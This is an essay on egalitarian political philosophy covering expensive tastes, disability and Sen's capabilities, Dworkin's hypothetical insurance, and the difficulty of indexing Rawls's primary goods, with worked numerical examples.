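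Arneson conceded in 1989 that if hard determinism is true, so that every choice has prior causes and nobody is responsible for anything, equal opportunity for welfare amounts to equal welfare. Cohen said that egalitarians might be stuck with the problem of free will, and that this was just "tough luck". He thought the problem was less serious if choice comes in degrees. For instance, the more relevant information Louis had when he took up claret, the less he can complain now.

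Holtug (2015) defends Cohen in *Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes*. Dworkin had argued that a view like Cohen's either collapses into equal welfare or depends on an account of luck that is incoherent or at least cannot justify redistribution. Holtug argues that Dworkin established neither. One reason to agree with him about the collapse is that Dworkin's argument works only if people must choose the source of their choices to be responsible for anything. We don't usually require this. A man who knows the odds and bets his savings on a horse seems responsible for losing them, although he did not choose to be the sort of person who likes a bet. Anyone who rejects this judgement must excuse Louis, but Cohen did not need to reject it.

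Knight raises a different threat of collapse, one that rests on Cohen's revised view of 2004 and does not depend on free will. By then, the main tastes that Cohen still refused to subsidise were chosen brute tastes, and Knight doubts that there are many. He imagines Jerry acquiring a taste for Diet Coke. If Jerry's parents brought him up to like it, or he came to like it after one sip when a barman served it by mistake, he did not choose the taste. If he deliberately set out to acquire it, he presumably thought this was worth doing, so his taste rests on a judgement and so is not brute.

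That leaves cases where Jerry chooses to take a sip without trying to acquire the taste. He may be curious about the flavour, or he may have decided to live by rolling dice. In each case he could have avoided the taste only by acting against his own judgement about what to do, which Cohen thought we should not demand. If Jerry acts on pure impulse, with no judgement, Knight thinks it would be even less fair to hold him responsible. The only other people to whom Cohen could refuse compensation are the very few who could get rid of their tastes without any burden. If they keep them, they are presumably acting on a judgement too.

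Knight treats the cases of curiosity too hastily. Cohen was worried about alienating people from what is deep in them, and a passing wish to know what a drink tastes like is not deep. Cohen could refuse to compensate people for tastes that come from shallow judgements and keep his exception for serious ones. But he would still have to compensate Louis if Louis is serious about wine, and equal opportunity for welfare was supposed to let egalitarians refuse Louis's claim.

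Knight suggests asking how far a judgement reduces someone's responsibility. One person might suffer great anguish if she had to act against her love of the theatre, while another might hardly notice. The first would then be less responsible for the cost of her taste and would have a better claim. Knight does not insist that judgements reduce responsibility at all, and he leaves that question to a fuller theory of responsibility. His suggestion fits Cohen's original principle better than a separate exception for judgemental tastes would. It also means that what Louis is owed depends on how hard it would have been for him to remain content with beer.

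### What Fred pays

Fred has not yet had a say in any of this. Suppose that he and Paul are the only two people involved and have 200 units of money between them. Fred needs 1 unit of money for each unit of welfare and Paul needs 2, so if w is the level that both can reach:

w + 2w = 200, which makes w about 67

Paul gets 133 and Fred keeps 67. Fred loses a third of his money and welfare, while Paul's welfare rises from 50 to 67. If the price of cameras rose until Paul needed 4 units of money for each unit of welfare, Fred would be left with only 40. Like Paul, Fred chose neither Paul's taste nor the price of cameras, and he may see no point in photography. A welfarist has to tell him to give up some of his fishing so that Paul can take pictures.

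Fred would pay less if the money went on something photographers could share, such as a public darkroom. If that reduced Paul's cost from 2 units to 1.25, both men could reach a level of about 89. But Fred would still have to pay for a building he would never use.

Some welfarists limit what Fred must give up by caring about more than equality. *Pluralist welfare egalitarianism and the expensive tastes objection* (2016) explores a theory that gives weight to efficiency as well as equality, partly because its authors doubt that Cohen's condition about responsibility answers the objection for every kind of theory. In the first calculation, the transfer to Paul reduces the two men's total welfare from 150 to 133, so anyone who cares about the total will stop short of full equality. But if claret and photography cost the same, concern for total welfare counts equally against helping Paul and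 helping Louis.

Arneson also moved away from strict equality. In his 1995 postscript he found it plausible that justice should promote people's well-being while giving extra weight to those who are badly off and those who are more deserving. He returned to his earlier ideal in *Equality of Opportunity for Welfare Defended and Recanted* (1999), a response to criticisms by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. If the badly off get extra weight, how much Fred owes depends on how much worse off Paul is. Each unit of money transferred from Fred to Paul lowers Fred's welfare by 1 unit and raises Paul's by half a unit. The transfer is worth making only as long as a gain to Paul counts for more than twice as much as the same gain to Fred.

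A resourcist avoids making Fred pay, but has to leave Paul with half as much welfare as Fred, although Paul has done nothing wrong or foolish. Rawls's remark about lack of foresight does not apply to Paul, and he did not choose his situation. The resourcist can tell him only that he has the same share of means as Fred, and that what it can buy depends on what other people want.

In practice the two sides might treat Paul much the same. Arneson accepted that governments know far too little to compare people's opportunities for welfare, and that citizens might not trust them with the information if they had it. An official could rarely tell Paul from a man who had never given fishing a chance. A welfarist might therefore settle for equal incomes as a rough substitute. But if good evidence showed that Paul was telling the truth, the welfarist, unlike the resourcist, would have a reason to give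 him some of Fred's money.

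## The wheelchair and the clotting treatment: people who need more to do the same

Paul would be better off if he could learn to enjoy fishing, but a haemophiliac, whose blood does not clot properly, cannot make himself safe by changing his tastes. In 1973 Arrow discussed the haemophiliac alongside the claret drinker, and estimated that the haemophiliac needed about $4,000 worth of clotting treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. If he and a neighbour each have an income of $10,000, an index based on income alone ranks them as equals, even though he has only $6,000 left after paying for treatment that the neighbour does not need.

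Arrow asked whether equal income means equality in such cases. If it doesn't, he argued, Rawls has to add health to the list of primary goods and then decide how much wealth makes up for a given degree of ill health. Arrow thought this would bring back all the difficulties of comparing people with different preferences, which a list of means was supposed to avoid.

One can accept Rawls's reply to the wine lover and still think it wrong to leave the haemophiliac with an ordinary income. But it is difficult to find a reason for helping the haemophiliac that would not also be a reason to pay for the wine lover's claret.

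### Sen's disabled man

In his 1979 lecture, Sen compared a disabled man with a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much satisfaction from any given income. Suppose that they have 200 units of money between them, that the disabled man's satisfaction is the square root of his income, and that the other man's is twice the square root of his. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total, moves money until the last unit adds the same amount of satisfaction for both. If a is the disabled man's income and b is the other man's, this happens when:

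1/(2√a) = 1/√b, so b = 4a

| | Disabled man's income | Other man's income | Disabled man's satisfaction | Other man's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total satisfaction | 40 | 160 | 6.3 | 25.3 |
| Difference principle, applied to income | 100 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Equal welfare | 160 | 40 | 12.6 | 12.6 |

The disabled man does worst under utilitarianism because he gets less out of money and therefore also receives less of it. Sen did not claim that this always happens. A utilitarian would favour the disabled man if extra income did more for him than for the other person, for example by paying for a hearing aid. Sen objected that nothing in the theory guarantees he will be favoured.

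Under the difference principle, the man gets neither more nor less because of his disability. Rawls had defended leaving such people aside by saying that hard cases can distract our moral perception by making us think of people distant from us whose fate arouses pity and anxiety. Sen replied that hard cases exist, and that leaving out disabilities for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake.

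Equal welfare seems to give the right answer, but Sen then supposed that the man is cheerful. Perhaps he has a jolly disposition, expects a reward in the afterlife, or accepts his condition as a just penalty for misdeeds in a past life. Suppose his cheerfulness adds 10 to his satisfaction at every level of income. With 100 each, both men now have a satisfaction of 20, so someone who wants equal welfare will leave their incomes equal. A utilitarian will still choose 40 and 160, because the man's cheerfulness does not change how much satisfaction he gains from an extra unit of money.

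The man still cannot get about. Sen concluded that if we think he should have help with this, our reason must be that he lacks a basic capability, in this case the ability to move around. He drew this conclusion because our reason cannot be that the help would produce a lot of satisfaction, that the man is unhappy, or that he has fewer primary goods than other people.

Sen also thought the example exposed an element of "fetishism" in Rawls's theory. He meant that Rawls treated goods as advantages in themselves, when advantage is a relation between goods and the person who has them. Utilitarians avoid this mistake because they value income only for what it does for people. But they consider only people's mental reactions to their goods, and a man can be cheerful even if he can't leave his house.

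Sen presented his proposal as an extension of Rawls's view. Rawls had already explained the value of income by what people can do with it, but he compared people's incomes rather than what they could do. Sen admitted that capabilities need an index too, and that its weights will depend partly on a society's conventions. He claimed only that capabilities are a partial guide to the part of morality that concerns equality.

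### Cohen's man with two misfortunes

Ten years later, Cohen built on Sen's case by describing a man with two conditions. His legs are paralysed, so he needs an expensive wheelchair. He can move his arms as well as anyone, perhaps better, but doing so causes severe muscle pain afterwards unless he takes an expensive medicine.

Egalitarians would give a disabled man a wheelchair without first asking how miserable he is. Cohen recalled Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who is happy by any standard and needs very little to stay that way. He therefore has plenty of welfare and plenty of opportunity for it. If he should still have a wheelchair, the case defeats both equal welfare and Arneson's equal opportunity for welfare. Cohen added that Tiny Tim might have to wait if people with sound limbs were desperately unhappy and could be helped. He argued only that Tiny Tim's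 happiness does not by itself cancel his claim to a wheelchair.

A welfarist could answer that disabled people are usually worse off, and that a government provides wheelchairs without asking about happiness because checking each case would cost too much. Cohen rejected this answer, as Sen had before him, and he seems right to. Even if an official could learn at no cost that Tiny Tim was happy, his happiness would be a strange reason to take back his wheelchair.

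The man with the painful muscles is a problem for resourcists. He can move his arms, so Cohen thought that someone who compensates only for missing resources has no reason to buy him the medicine. Cohen distinguished between what is difficult and what is costly. Carrying a friend to Heathrow on the back of his bicycle would be very difficult for Cohen, but not costly, since he would enjoy the challenge. Writing the friend a cheque for £500 would be costly but not difficult. Moving his arms is easy for the man, but the pain makes it very costly.

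A resourcist may reply that the man does lack a resource, namely the ability to move his arms without pain. Cohen granted this, but said that anyone who has to describe the resource this way is appealing to welfare in resourcist language. He thought ordinary illnesses such as arthritis show the same thing. Arthritis makes movement both difficult and painful, and it would be odd for an egalitarian to care about the difficulty but not the pain.

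Cohen's own measure, equal access to advantage, covers both the legs and the arms. The need for the wheelchair shows that welfare cannot be the only measure, and the need for the medicine shows that at least one kind of suffering counts in its own right. But the wine lover's claim requires every kind of dissatisfaction to count, and that does not follow.

### How Rawls made room for illness

In his 1982 essay in Sen and Williams's collection, Rawls assumed a normal range of capacities because he thought the first problem of justice concerns people who can cooperate fully with one another over a complete life. He suggested that legislators could decide how much to spend on these people's ordinary medical needs once they knew how often illnesses and accidents occur. He wrote that this solution might be extended to harder cases if it worked, but that the idea of primary goods might have to be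 abandoned if it didn't.

Rawls further conceded in a footnote that he believed a theory would need a different or more comprehensive notion than primary goods to deal with special health needs, and that Sen's basic capabilities might be "an essential complement" to primary goods. So he never told the haemophiliac to adjust his ends, as he had told the wine lover.

In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) replied more fully to Sen. He denied that he had ignored capabilities, arguing that the two moral powers are capabilities and that he had based his list of primary goods on them. He then distinguished two kinds of difference between people.

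Some differences lie above the minimum needed to be a fully cooperating member of society. People vary, for example, in how impartial and perceptive they are, and those with more of these qualities are more likely to become judges. Rawls would make sure everyone had an education and a fair chance to compete for office, but he would not measure such differences or compensate for them.

Illness and accidents can push people below the minimum for a time. For these cases, Rawls relied on the flexibility of the index. Legislators can fill in its details later, when they know more about a society's circumstances. Income and wealth can include government services, such as health care and clean air, as well as private money. The index also measures what people can expect over a whole life, not what they receive in a particular year.

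Suppose that one person in 10,000 needs Arrow's treatment, at $4,000 a year. The government can guarantee it to everyone for 40 cents per person a year. Before anyone knows who will need the treatment, all citizens have the same expectation of getting it. Afterwards, one person in every 10,000 receives $4,000 worth of care and the other 9,999 receive none, but all have had the same guarantee.

Rawls would have legislators extend such guarantees until further spending on health lowered the overall expectations of the least advantaged group. This helps answer another of Arrow's objections, that a rule of helping the worst-off person first would seem to require medical procedures that might keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that would reduce everyone else to poverty. Rawls could refuse such procedures because he considered the expectations of a whole social group,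 whose members also need schools, pensions and wages. A drawback of this answer is that the sickest person in a society may be much worse off than anyone in the group whose prospects the legislators are trying to raise.

Rawls can also rank treatments without having to compare how much patients want them. On his view, care that lets people return to their normal lives is very urgent, while cosmetic medicine is not obviously a need at all.

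Haemophilia fits this scheme imperfectly, because Rawls was writing about people who fall ill for a time and the haemophiliac was born with his condition. Before treatment became available, he might have had little prospect of a normal working life. But the reasoning extends to him fairly easily, since treatment lets him live and work like other citizens. It also extends to a paralysed man who can do his job once he has a wheelchair and a ramp at the office door.

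It does not apply to someone whose disabilities are so severe that no treatment or equipment would enable her to cooperate in this way. Rawls took it as obvious that we have duties to her, but he could not say how much weight they have against other claims. He said he did not know how far his theory could extend to such cases, and that if Sen had a plausible view of them, his theory might be able to include it.

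### Dworkin's hypothetical insurance

Dworkin counts bodily powers as resources, so he cannot leave disability to a later stage. If he did, the division of resources on his island would fail the envy test, because a blind survivor might well prefer a sighted neighbour's resources, eyesight included, to her own. She also cannot insure herself. According to Pomona College's lecture notes, nobody would sell insurance to a person born blind except at a price above the cost of her care.

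Dworkin therefore asks what insurance people would have bought if they had not known whether they were disabled. Suppose that 10,000 people have incomes of 20,000 each, that one in 100 of them is blind, and that blindness adds 12,000 a year to a person's expenses. Cautious people would choose enough cover to pay for all of this. Bolder people would choose 8,000 and keep the difference in premiums. If the two groups are the same size, the average policy pays 10,000 and costs everyone 100:

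100 × 10,000 = 10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000

The government then taxes everyone 100 and pays 10,000 to each of the 100 blind people. A blind person then has 29,900 and a sighted person 19,900.

Dworkin later used the same idea to decide how much a society should spend on medicine. Crooked Timber's *Dworkin, death-panels, drug research etc* (2009) reports that he assumes the society's economic structure is already just, everyone knows what treatments cost and how well they work, and nobody knows how likely any particular person is to fall ill. A fair health service provides whatever people would buy in a free market under these conditions. They would almost certainly pay 40 cents a year for the clotting treatment. Few would live in poverty to pay for insurance covering a procedure that would barely keep them alive.

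One weakness of the scheme is that the blind people in the example end up 2,000 short of what they need, because half of the imaginary buyers were willing to take a risk. Another set of Pomona College notes raises this objection, along with the question of how insurance that nobody bought can turn bad brute luck into the kind of luck a person has accepted. Anderson made both points in her 1999 article. People with rare disabilities may get little under such a scheme, since few buyers would bother to insure against them. And even if every prudent person would buy cover for plastic surgery to correct minor defects, it would not follow that citizens owe one another that cover.

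Sen's two men raise a more awkward problem. Suppose an insurance buyer has an even chance of being either man and wants the greatest expected satisfaction. He would choose to have 40 if he was disabled and 160 if he was not, because money would do more for him in the second case. The insurance would then take money from the disabled man. *Egalitarianism, option luck*, which tests insurance markets against several criteria for a fair allocation, also finds Dworkin's device "highly problematic". Dworkin could reply that sensible people want to be able to see and move about, and do not simply maximize expected satisfaction. That is probably true, but then the importance of these abilities explains why the disabled man should get more, and the insurance market only helps to decide how much.

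### Pogge's resources and Anderson's citizens

By this point resourcists and capability theorists may seem to agree about most cases. Pogge defends a broadly Rawlsian view in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* and argues that the real disagreement is only over whether a public standard of justice should take account of the different rates at which people turn resources into valuable activities and states because of their physical and mental constitutions.

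Many of Sen's other examples do not bear on this. Sen observed that a family's income may hide how little its daughters receive, that a poor person in a rich country may be unable to take part in community life, and that crime and pollution make incomes worth less. Pogge answers that a resourcist can count each person's share within the family, treat relative income as important, and include public goods. On this view, Sen has shown that money is a crude measure of resources. For example, a resourcist who counts housing can tell from Joan's draughty house that she has less than Edith, without finding out anything about Joan's body.

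Like Rawls, Pogge counts only social goods as resources, but he includes education, health care and employment among them. He would choose and weigh these goods by what human beings normally need. He denies that this makes him a capability theorist, because he still judges a society by how it distributes the goods. The haemophiliac can therefore claim the same access to medical care as everyone else. But if the standard package does much less for one citizen than for another because of his constitution, there is no injustice by Pogge's standard. Pogge notes that Rawls rejected a general principle of redress for poor natural endowments, but adds that people with poor endowments would do far better under the difference principle than they have in the past.

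One argument for this restraint is that a government that set out to correct the countless differences between people's bodies would need a great deal of information about its citizens. Pogge also fears that a capability standard would stigmatise people, since they would have to present themselves as naturally inferior to get help. But it is hard to say what a standard package of health care should contain without asking what it enables people to do. A man with a rare disease may have the same insurance as his neighbour and find that it covers nothing he needs.

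Anderson holds that the capabilities citizens owe each other are the ones they need to avoid oppression and to live as equals in a democracy. People must be able to function as human beings, which requires food, shelter and medical care; as participants in the economy; and as citizens who can vote, speak and use public places. Being bad at cards takes away none of these capabilities, so society doesn't owe bad players lessons.

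Anderson's view also affects the form that help should take. If a town hall has steps and no ramp, a wheelchair user who receives a cheque still cannot attend the meeting. Anderson thinks that remedies should match the injustice, and that private satisfactions do not make up for public exclusion. The man asks for the ramp because he is a citizen like the others. This partly answers Pogge's worry about stigma, which Anderson shares. She accuses luck egalitarians of offering humiliating aid to people they regard as innately inferior.

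In *Measuring Justice*, a review of a collection on this dispute, Nine lists Pogge and Erin Kelly as defenders of primary goods and Anderson and Arneson as defenders of capabilities. Arneson's inclusion shows that people can come to defend capabilities from welfarism as well as from Rawls.

Anderson's standard has a limit much like Rawls's. Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* asks what she would say about people with terminal illnesses or mental disabilities who could not live as social equals even with good care. The notes suggest that she might appeal to humanitarian reasons unrelated to equality. If so, a capability theorist who looks only to equal citizenship also needs a further reason to help the people Rawls left out. Sen's broader list covers them better, since being fed and sheltered matters whether or not a person can ever vote.

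### Is a craving a disability?

If society pays for the clotting treatment because the haemophiliac needs more than others, the wine lover can say that he needs more too. Dworkin's imaginary buyers do not insure against the wine lover's taste, because they know what they want from life and are ignorant only about their handicaps and the demand for their skills. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* asks what justifies hiding one kind of information and not the other. Dworkin cannot answer by appealing to the insurance market, since its result depends on what the buyers know. He has to rely on his claim that people identify with their tastes and do not regard them as bad luck.

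Sen's idea of conversion suggests a better test, which is to compare what two people can do with the same means, leaving aside how pleased they are. On bread and beans, the wine lover and the bean eater can both stay healthy, work and see their friends. On the same income, the haemophiliac can't climb a ladder safely, but his neighbour can. Paul can do as much as Fred on the same income. Neither can afford much photography, though Fred doesn't mind.

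The test depends on how we describe what people can do. If the list of abilities includes "being able to enjoy one's dinner", the wine lover fails the test, and so does anyone else with an expensive taste. A capability theorist therefore has to leave general satisfaction off the list, or she will end up measuring welfare. She can justify this by keeping to what Scanlon called central interests, such as moving about, eating and being safe from injury.

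A craving can still count as a disability. A man who depends on alcohol may shake so badly without it that he cannot hold a cup or keep a job. He lacks abilities that others have, even if he started drinking because he loved wine. The remedy is whatever restores those abilities, usually medical treatment. Some countries prescribe heroin to long-term users when other treatments have failed, so a government may supply the thing a person craves. It does this so that they can keep a home and stay alive, and it owes them no more of the drug once that is achieved. On this account, it doesn't matter whether a person disowns the craving, whereas Dworkin's exception for unwanted tastes requires that they do.

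Cohen's man with painful arms is the hardest case for this approach. He needs medicine for the pain, but unless the pain keeps him from using his arms, he can already do everything that other people can. The simplest solution is to add freedom from severe pain to the list. Pain is bad for nearly everyone, whatever their ends, and doctors treat it as a medical need without asking patients to show that their lives are going badly overall. Adding it concedes to Cohen that how people feel sometimes matters in itself. The wine lover may say that his misery is painful too, and if it becomes a serious depression, he has a claim to treatment for the depression but not to the wine.

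People who feel the cold fall somewhere between the haemophiliac and people with expensive tastes. If Joan's poor circulation puts her at risk of hypothermia in a room where Edith is safe, she needs more fuel to do the same things, and her case is like the haemophiliac's. If she is safe but mildly uncomfortable, her complaint looks more like a taste. Many actual cases lie between these two, and a government would have to draw a partly arbitrary line.

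The capability approach measures what people are able to do, wherever it draws the line. Sen's example is a rich man who fasts. He may be as undernourished as a man who cannot afford food, but he has the capability to eat well and does not use it. Pogge agrees that Rawls shares this emphasis on options, since Rawls also looked at the means people have access to and not at what they consume. So a capability theorist can hold people responsible for their ends much as Rawls did. She also counts bodily powers, equipment and accessible buildings among the means that society must consider, and she checks whether those means work for the person who has them. Once the haemophiliac has his treatment, he may spend the rest of his income on claret, but if he cannot afford enough of it, he is in the same position as the wine lover.

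## Income against free time: combining primary goods in one index

The haemophiliac and his neighbour differ in what they can do with the same income. Two people in perfect health can also be hard to compare, because each may have more of a different primary good. Legislators therefore need an index of these goods to find the least advantaged group.

Suppose hospital cleaners earn 22,000 a year and have no say in how the hospital runs, while members of a fruit-growing cooperative earn 19,000 and vote on its plans. Rawls counts the powers of a position as a primary good alongside income. If the vote is worth 2,000 a year, the fruit growers have the equivalent of 21,000 and are the least advantaged. If it is worth 5,000, they have the equivalent of 24,000 and the cleaners are the least advantaged. A legislator choosing between a tax credit for cleaners and a subsidy for cooperatives can't apply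 the difference principle until someone puts a value on the vote.

### How Rawls shrinks the problem

Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, quotes the passage of *A Theory of Justice* in which Rawls tried to make the indexing problem manageable. Under his priority rules, everyone has the same basic liberties and fair opportunity, and nobody may trade these for money, so only authority, income and wealth need weights in the index.

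Rawls also thought that exact weights are needed only for comparing the people at the bottom. Legislators don't have to decide whether a judge has a better bundle than a surgeon if both are clearly better placed than the cleaners. He expected that in many cases it would be easy to tell who is better placed, since those people often have more of every good that is unequally shared.

Rawls proposed setting the weights for the least advantaged group by asking which combination of goods it would be rational for a representative member of that group to prefer. He admitted that this relies on intuitive estimates. Fleurbaey finds the proposal vague and suspects that it involves some kind of averaging. It also looks circular in the example above, because cleaners and fruit growers may value a workplace vote differently, and we don't know which group to ask until we know which one is worse off.

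Arrow wrote that with two or more primary goods on the list, weighing them is in principle as hard as comparing people's welfare, the difficulty Rawls had hoped to avoid. People would exchange the goods at different rates, so anyone who picks a single rate must either treat some people's preferences as the standard for everyone or find a standard that doesn't come from preferences. Arrow added that if Rawls could avoid this problem by reducing everything to one good, utilitarians could do the same and add up people's amounts of it. He granted Rawls one advantage, because finding the worst-off person requires only a ranking, whereas adding requires units that mean the same for everybody.

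Rawls answered in 1982 that an economist might well see his index as "merely ad hoc patchwork", and that this reaction was partly right. He wanted a fair basis for sharing goods among people whose aims conflict, and he thought moral reasons should guide the choice of weights. But this doesn't settle the weights, and some of the difficulties arise whatever the weights are.

### Ann and Bob

Ann and Bob each have some income, in hundreds a week, and some free time, in hours a day. Ann cares mostly about time and Bob mostly about money:

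Ann: U = income + 5 × free time

Bob: U = 5 × income + free time

The formulas show only which bundles Ann and Bob each prefer, and the argument does not depend on comparing their numbers. Their society can have either of two economic systems, X or Y.

| | Ann's income and free time | Bob's income and free time | Ann's U | Bob's U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (2, 8) | (8, 2) | 42 | 42 |
| Y | (9, 3) | (3, 9) | 24 | 24 |

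Ann and Bob both prefer X. In Y, Ann works long hours for money she has little use for, while Bob has plenty of free time but little money to spend.

Suppose that officials compare people by a shared index, which assigns a bundle the same score whoever holds it and a higher score when either good increases. In Y, the bundle (9, 3) has more of both goods than (8, 2) in X, and the other bundle, (3, 9), has more of both than (2, 8). Every bundle in X therefore has a counterpart in Y that scores higher, whatever the weights, so both the lowest score and the total are higher in Y.

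| Weights applied to both people | Ann in X | Bob in X | Ann in Y | Bob in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Ann's weights | 42 | 18 | 24 | 48 |
| Bob's weights | 18 | 42 | 48 | 24 |

Even Ann's weights favour Y if officials apply them to everyone. By her standards, Bob is badly off in X because he has almost no free time, and he would no longer be badly off in Y, but Bob doesn't want the change.

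A government that followed the difference principle using any such index would replace X with Y even though both its citizens prefer X. This would violate the Pareto principle, the rule that if everyone prefers one arrangement to another, the preferred arrangement is better.

Dworkin's envy test gives a different result from the index. In Y, Ann and Bob would each rather have the other's bundle, and in X neither would. If they work for the same employer, they can leave Y by trading shifts, so that Ann works six hours a day less and gives up 600 a week, and Bob does the reverse. Each then has a U of 48, higher than either had in X. But the trade leaves the same two bundles in the society, so a shared index gives the same pair of scores before and after.

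A defender of Rawls can point out that free choice of occupation is also a primary good and takes priority over income, so people in a just society would seldom be stuck in Y. That is a good answer if the jobs are interchangeable, but it doesn't help if Ann is a ship's engineer, Bob teaches the piano, and the real choice is between an economy with short shifts at sea and plenty of pupils and one with long shifts and few pupils.

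### The general results

The trouble comes from what looked like the safest part of Rawls's procedure, the idea that someone with more of every good is better off. It doesn't depend on the numbers in this example. Fleurbaey lists several authors who have noticed that this idea conflicts with the Pareto principle, beginning with the philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1979. In *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, Gibbard objected that Rawls gave no adequate directions for constructing the index, even though it gives the difference principle its content.

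Sen had hoped to compare bundles without settling on one set of weights. Under what he called the intersection approach, we rank one bundle above another only when it ranks higher under every reasonable set of weights, and we leave other cases open. He thought this could take us "quite a distance". For instance, Ann and Bob both rank (9, 3) above (8, 2), so it seems harmless to conclude that whoever has (9, 3) is better off than whoever has (8, 2).

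Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, showed that the intersection approach is incompatible with the Pareto principle unless people have identical preferences. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls had commented favourably on Sen's suggestion and written that the index problem has no solution unless citizens' plans of life require roughly the same kind of primary goods. Avoiding the conflict that Brun and Tungodden identified requires much more than rough similarity. The economist John Weymark published compact proofs in this area in 2013.

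In the same year, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *Liberal Resourcism*, put the conflict in terms of how well off people are, without mentioning the choice between whole economies. They assume that two people may rank a pair of bundles in opposite ways, and that a measure of advantage should reflect each person's own ranking when it compares that person's possible situations. They also assume that very small changes in a bundle don't upset a ranking and that rankings never run in a circle. No measure can meet these conditions if it also treats anyone with more of everything as at least as well off. Ann and Bob's bundles show how a circle arises:

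1. Ann is better off with (2, 8) than with (9, 3), because she ranks them that way.
2. Ann with (9, 3) is better off than Bob with (8, 2), because she has more of both goods.
3. Bob is better off with (8, 2) than with (3, 9), because he ranks them that way.
4. Bob with (3, 9) is better off than Ann with (2, 8), because he has more of both goods.

It follows that Ann with (2, 8) is better off than Ann with (2, 8), which is absurd.

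The same absurdity follows from the weaker assumption that two people with the same bundle are equally well off. Ann prefers (3, 9) to (9, 3), and Bob prefers (9, 3) to (3, 9). If each is better off with the bundle they prefer, then anyone with (3, 9) is better off than anyone with (9, 3), because of Ann's preference, and also worse off, because of Bob's, so the ranking is again circular. Rawls's formula g = f(x, p) commits him to this weaker assumption, since it gives people with the same goods the same index number. Tungodden and Vallentyne conclude that liberals must give up the standard versions of Rawls's, Dworkin's and Sen's measures.

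Their example compares a person who has 100 oranges and 1 apple but cares almost exclusively for apples with a person who has 99 oranges and no apples and cares almost exclusively for oranges. The apple lover has more of both fruits, but it would be strange to call her better off. Anyone who does so is judging her by the orange lover's view of what matters.

Fleurbaey proves that the conflict also arises if officials compare people's sets of options instead of the bundles they end up with, as one might propose because primary goods are means. He accepts that it is less bad to give someone a poorly composed set than a poorly composed bundle, because the set still leaves some choice, but he thinks a set that suited the person would be better still. Officials would also need weights to compare the sets. Suppose one tax system lets people take home 10 an hour, and another lets them take home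 5 an hour and adds a grant of 30 a day. Neither offers more to everyone, because someone who works eight hours gets 80 under the first and 70 under the second, while someone who works three hours gets 30 and 45.

### Giving up the Pareto principle

Rawls can escape the contradiction by denying that Ann and Bob's shared preference settles what is just. In *Justice as Fairness*, he says that people applying his principles do not consider how far citizens' preferences are fulfilled. Even his idea of efficiency uses shares of primary goods. His diagram of the difference principle measures the positions of the more and less advantaged groups by an index, and a point is efficient if neither group can get a larger share without the other getting a smaller one. With equal weights, moving from X to Y raises both scores from 10 to 12, so it is an improvement by this definition.

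Rawls had already departed from the Pareto principle by giving liberty priority. He would forbid citizens to sell their votes for higher wages even if they all wanted to. But in that case he can explain to them that political liberty protects their two moral powers, and that he ranks their interest in these powers above their interest in their current aims.

Y is much harder to justify to Ann and Bob. Neither needs it to act as a free and equal citizen, unless two hours a day is too little for Bob to follow politics or think about his life. Y would give them more primary goods but less of what they want those goods for. This makes Sen's charge of fetishism more pressing than it was in the wine lover's case, where the bean eater could object to the government looking beyond means because someone else would have to pay. Here, nobody would object to choosing X over Y.

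A Rawlsian might reply that officials rarely know what everyone prefers and that the index is only a public rule of thumb. This is reasonable, but it implies that a society should be ready to set the index aside if it learns that everyone prefers X.

### Leaving some comparisons open

To avoid needing an index, Gibbard proposed a version of the difference principle that uses a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities. A partial ordering can leave some pairs unranked, so nobody has to invent weights just to complete the ranking.

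Tungodden and Vallentyne also accept gaps. At a minimum, they would say that, of two people with the same preferences, the one with more of every good is better off. They then extend this to people whose preferences have the same structure but favour different goods. Ann's preferences are Bob's with income and free time exchanged, so a measure that is neutral between their ways of life should count Ann with (2, 8) as being as well off as Bob with (8, 2). This avoids the circle because it never compares Ann with Bob simply by who has more of each good.

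Few pairs of people match like this, and even Ann and Bob may not. Tungodden and Vallentyne mention in a note that income has no upper limit but leisure is limited to 24 hours a day, so the two goods can't play mirrored roles in people's preferences. Their theory would then be unable to compare two people who differ over work and leisure, which is probably the most common difference of this kind. They acknowledge that a measure with so many gaps may be of little use in guiding policy.

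The gaps matter because legislators must identify the worst-off group to apply the difference principle. If they can't rank the cleaners and the fruit growers, they can still adopt any policy that helps both. But they need another basis for deciding when a policy helps one group and harms the other, and most tax policies help some people and harm others.

### Using people's own preferences without comparing their welfare

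In a 1990 article, Arneson presented Rawls with a dilemma. If the index uses the same weights for everyone, people with unusual preferences can complain that society is judging their situation by someone else's idea of a good life. Rawls wanted to avoid perfectionism, the view that society should judge lives in this way. If the index instead follows each person's preferences, it seems to turn into a measure of welfare.

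Fleurbaey argues, as the economist John Roemer had suggested, that there is a third option, which is to use each person's ranking of bundles without asking how satisfied anyone is. One method is to choose a reference bundle, say one unit of income and one unit of free time, and ask how many of these bundles each person would find exactly as good as what they have. In X, Ann has a U of 42, and each reference bundle gives her 6, so her situation is worth 7 reference bundles to her. The same holds for Bob. In Y, each of them has a U of 24, which is worth only 4 reference bundles. This measure ranks X above Y, as Ann and Bob do. It doesn't measure how happy Ann is, because doubling all her U numbers would change neither which bundles she prefers nor the result.

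The method has to look beyond the bundles that people hold. Fleurbaey proves that a measure can't avoid welfarism if it respects people's preferences and considers only how satisfied they are with what they have. He defends using the extra information with an example about equal division. If one person does better than she would with an equal share of everything available, and another does worse than he would with such a share, the second person is arguably less well treated. In X, the total is 10 units of each good, so an equal share is (5, 5), which both Ann and Bob would find worse than what they have. In Y, an equal share is (6, 6), which both would find better.

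Someone still has to choose the reference bundle, and the choice affects who counts as worse off.

| Reference bundle | Ann in X | Bob in X | Ann in Y | Bob in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| (2, 1) | 6 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| (1, 2) | 3.8 | 6 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

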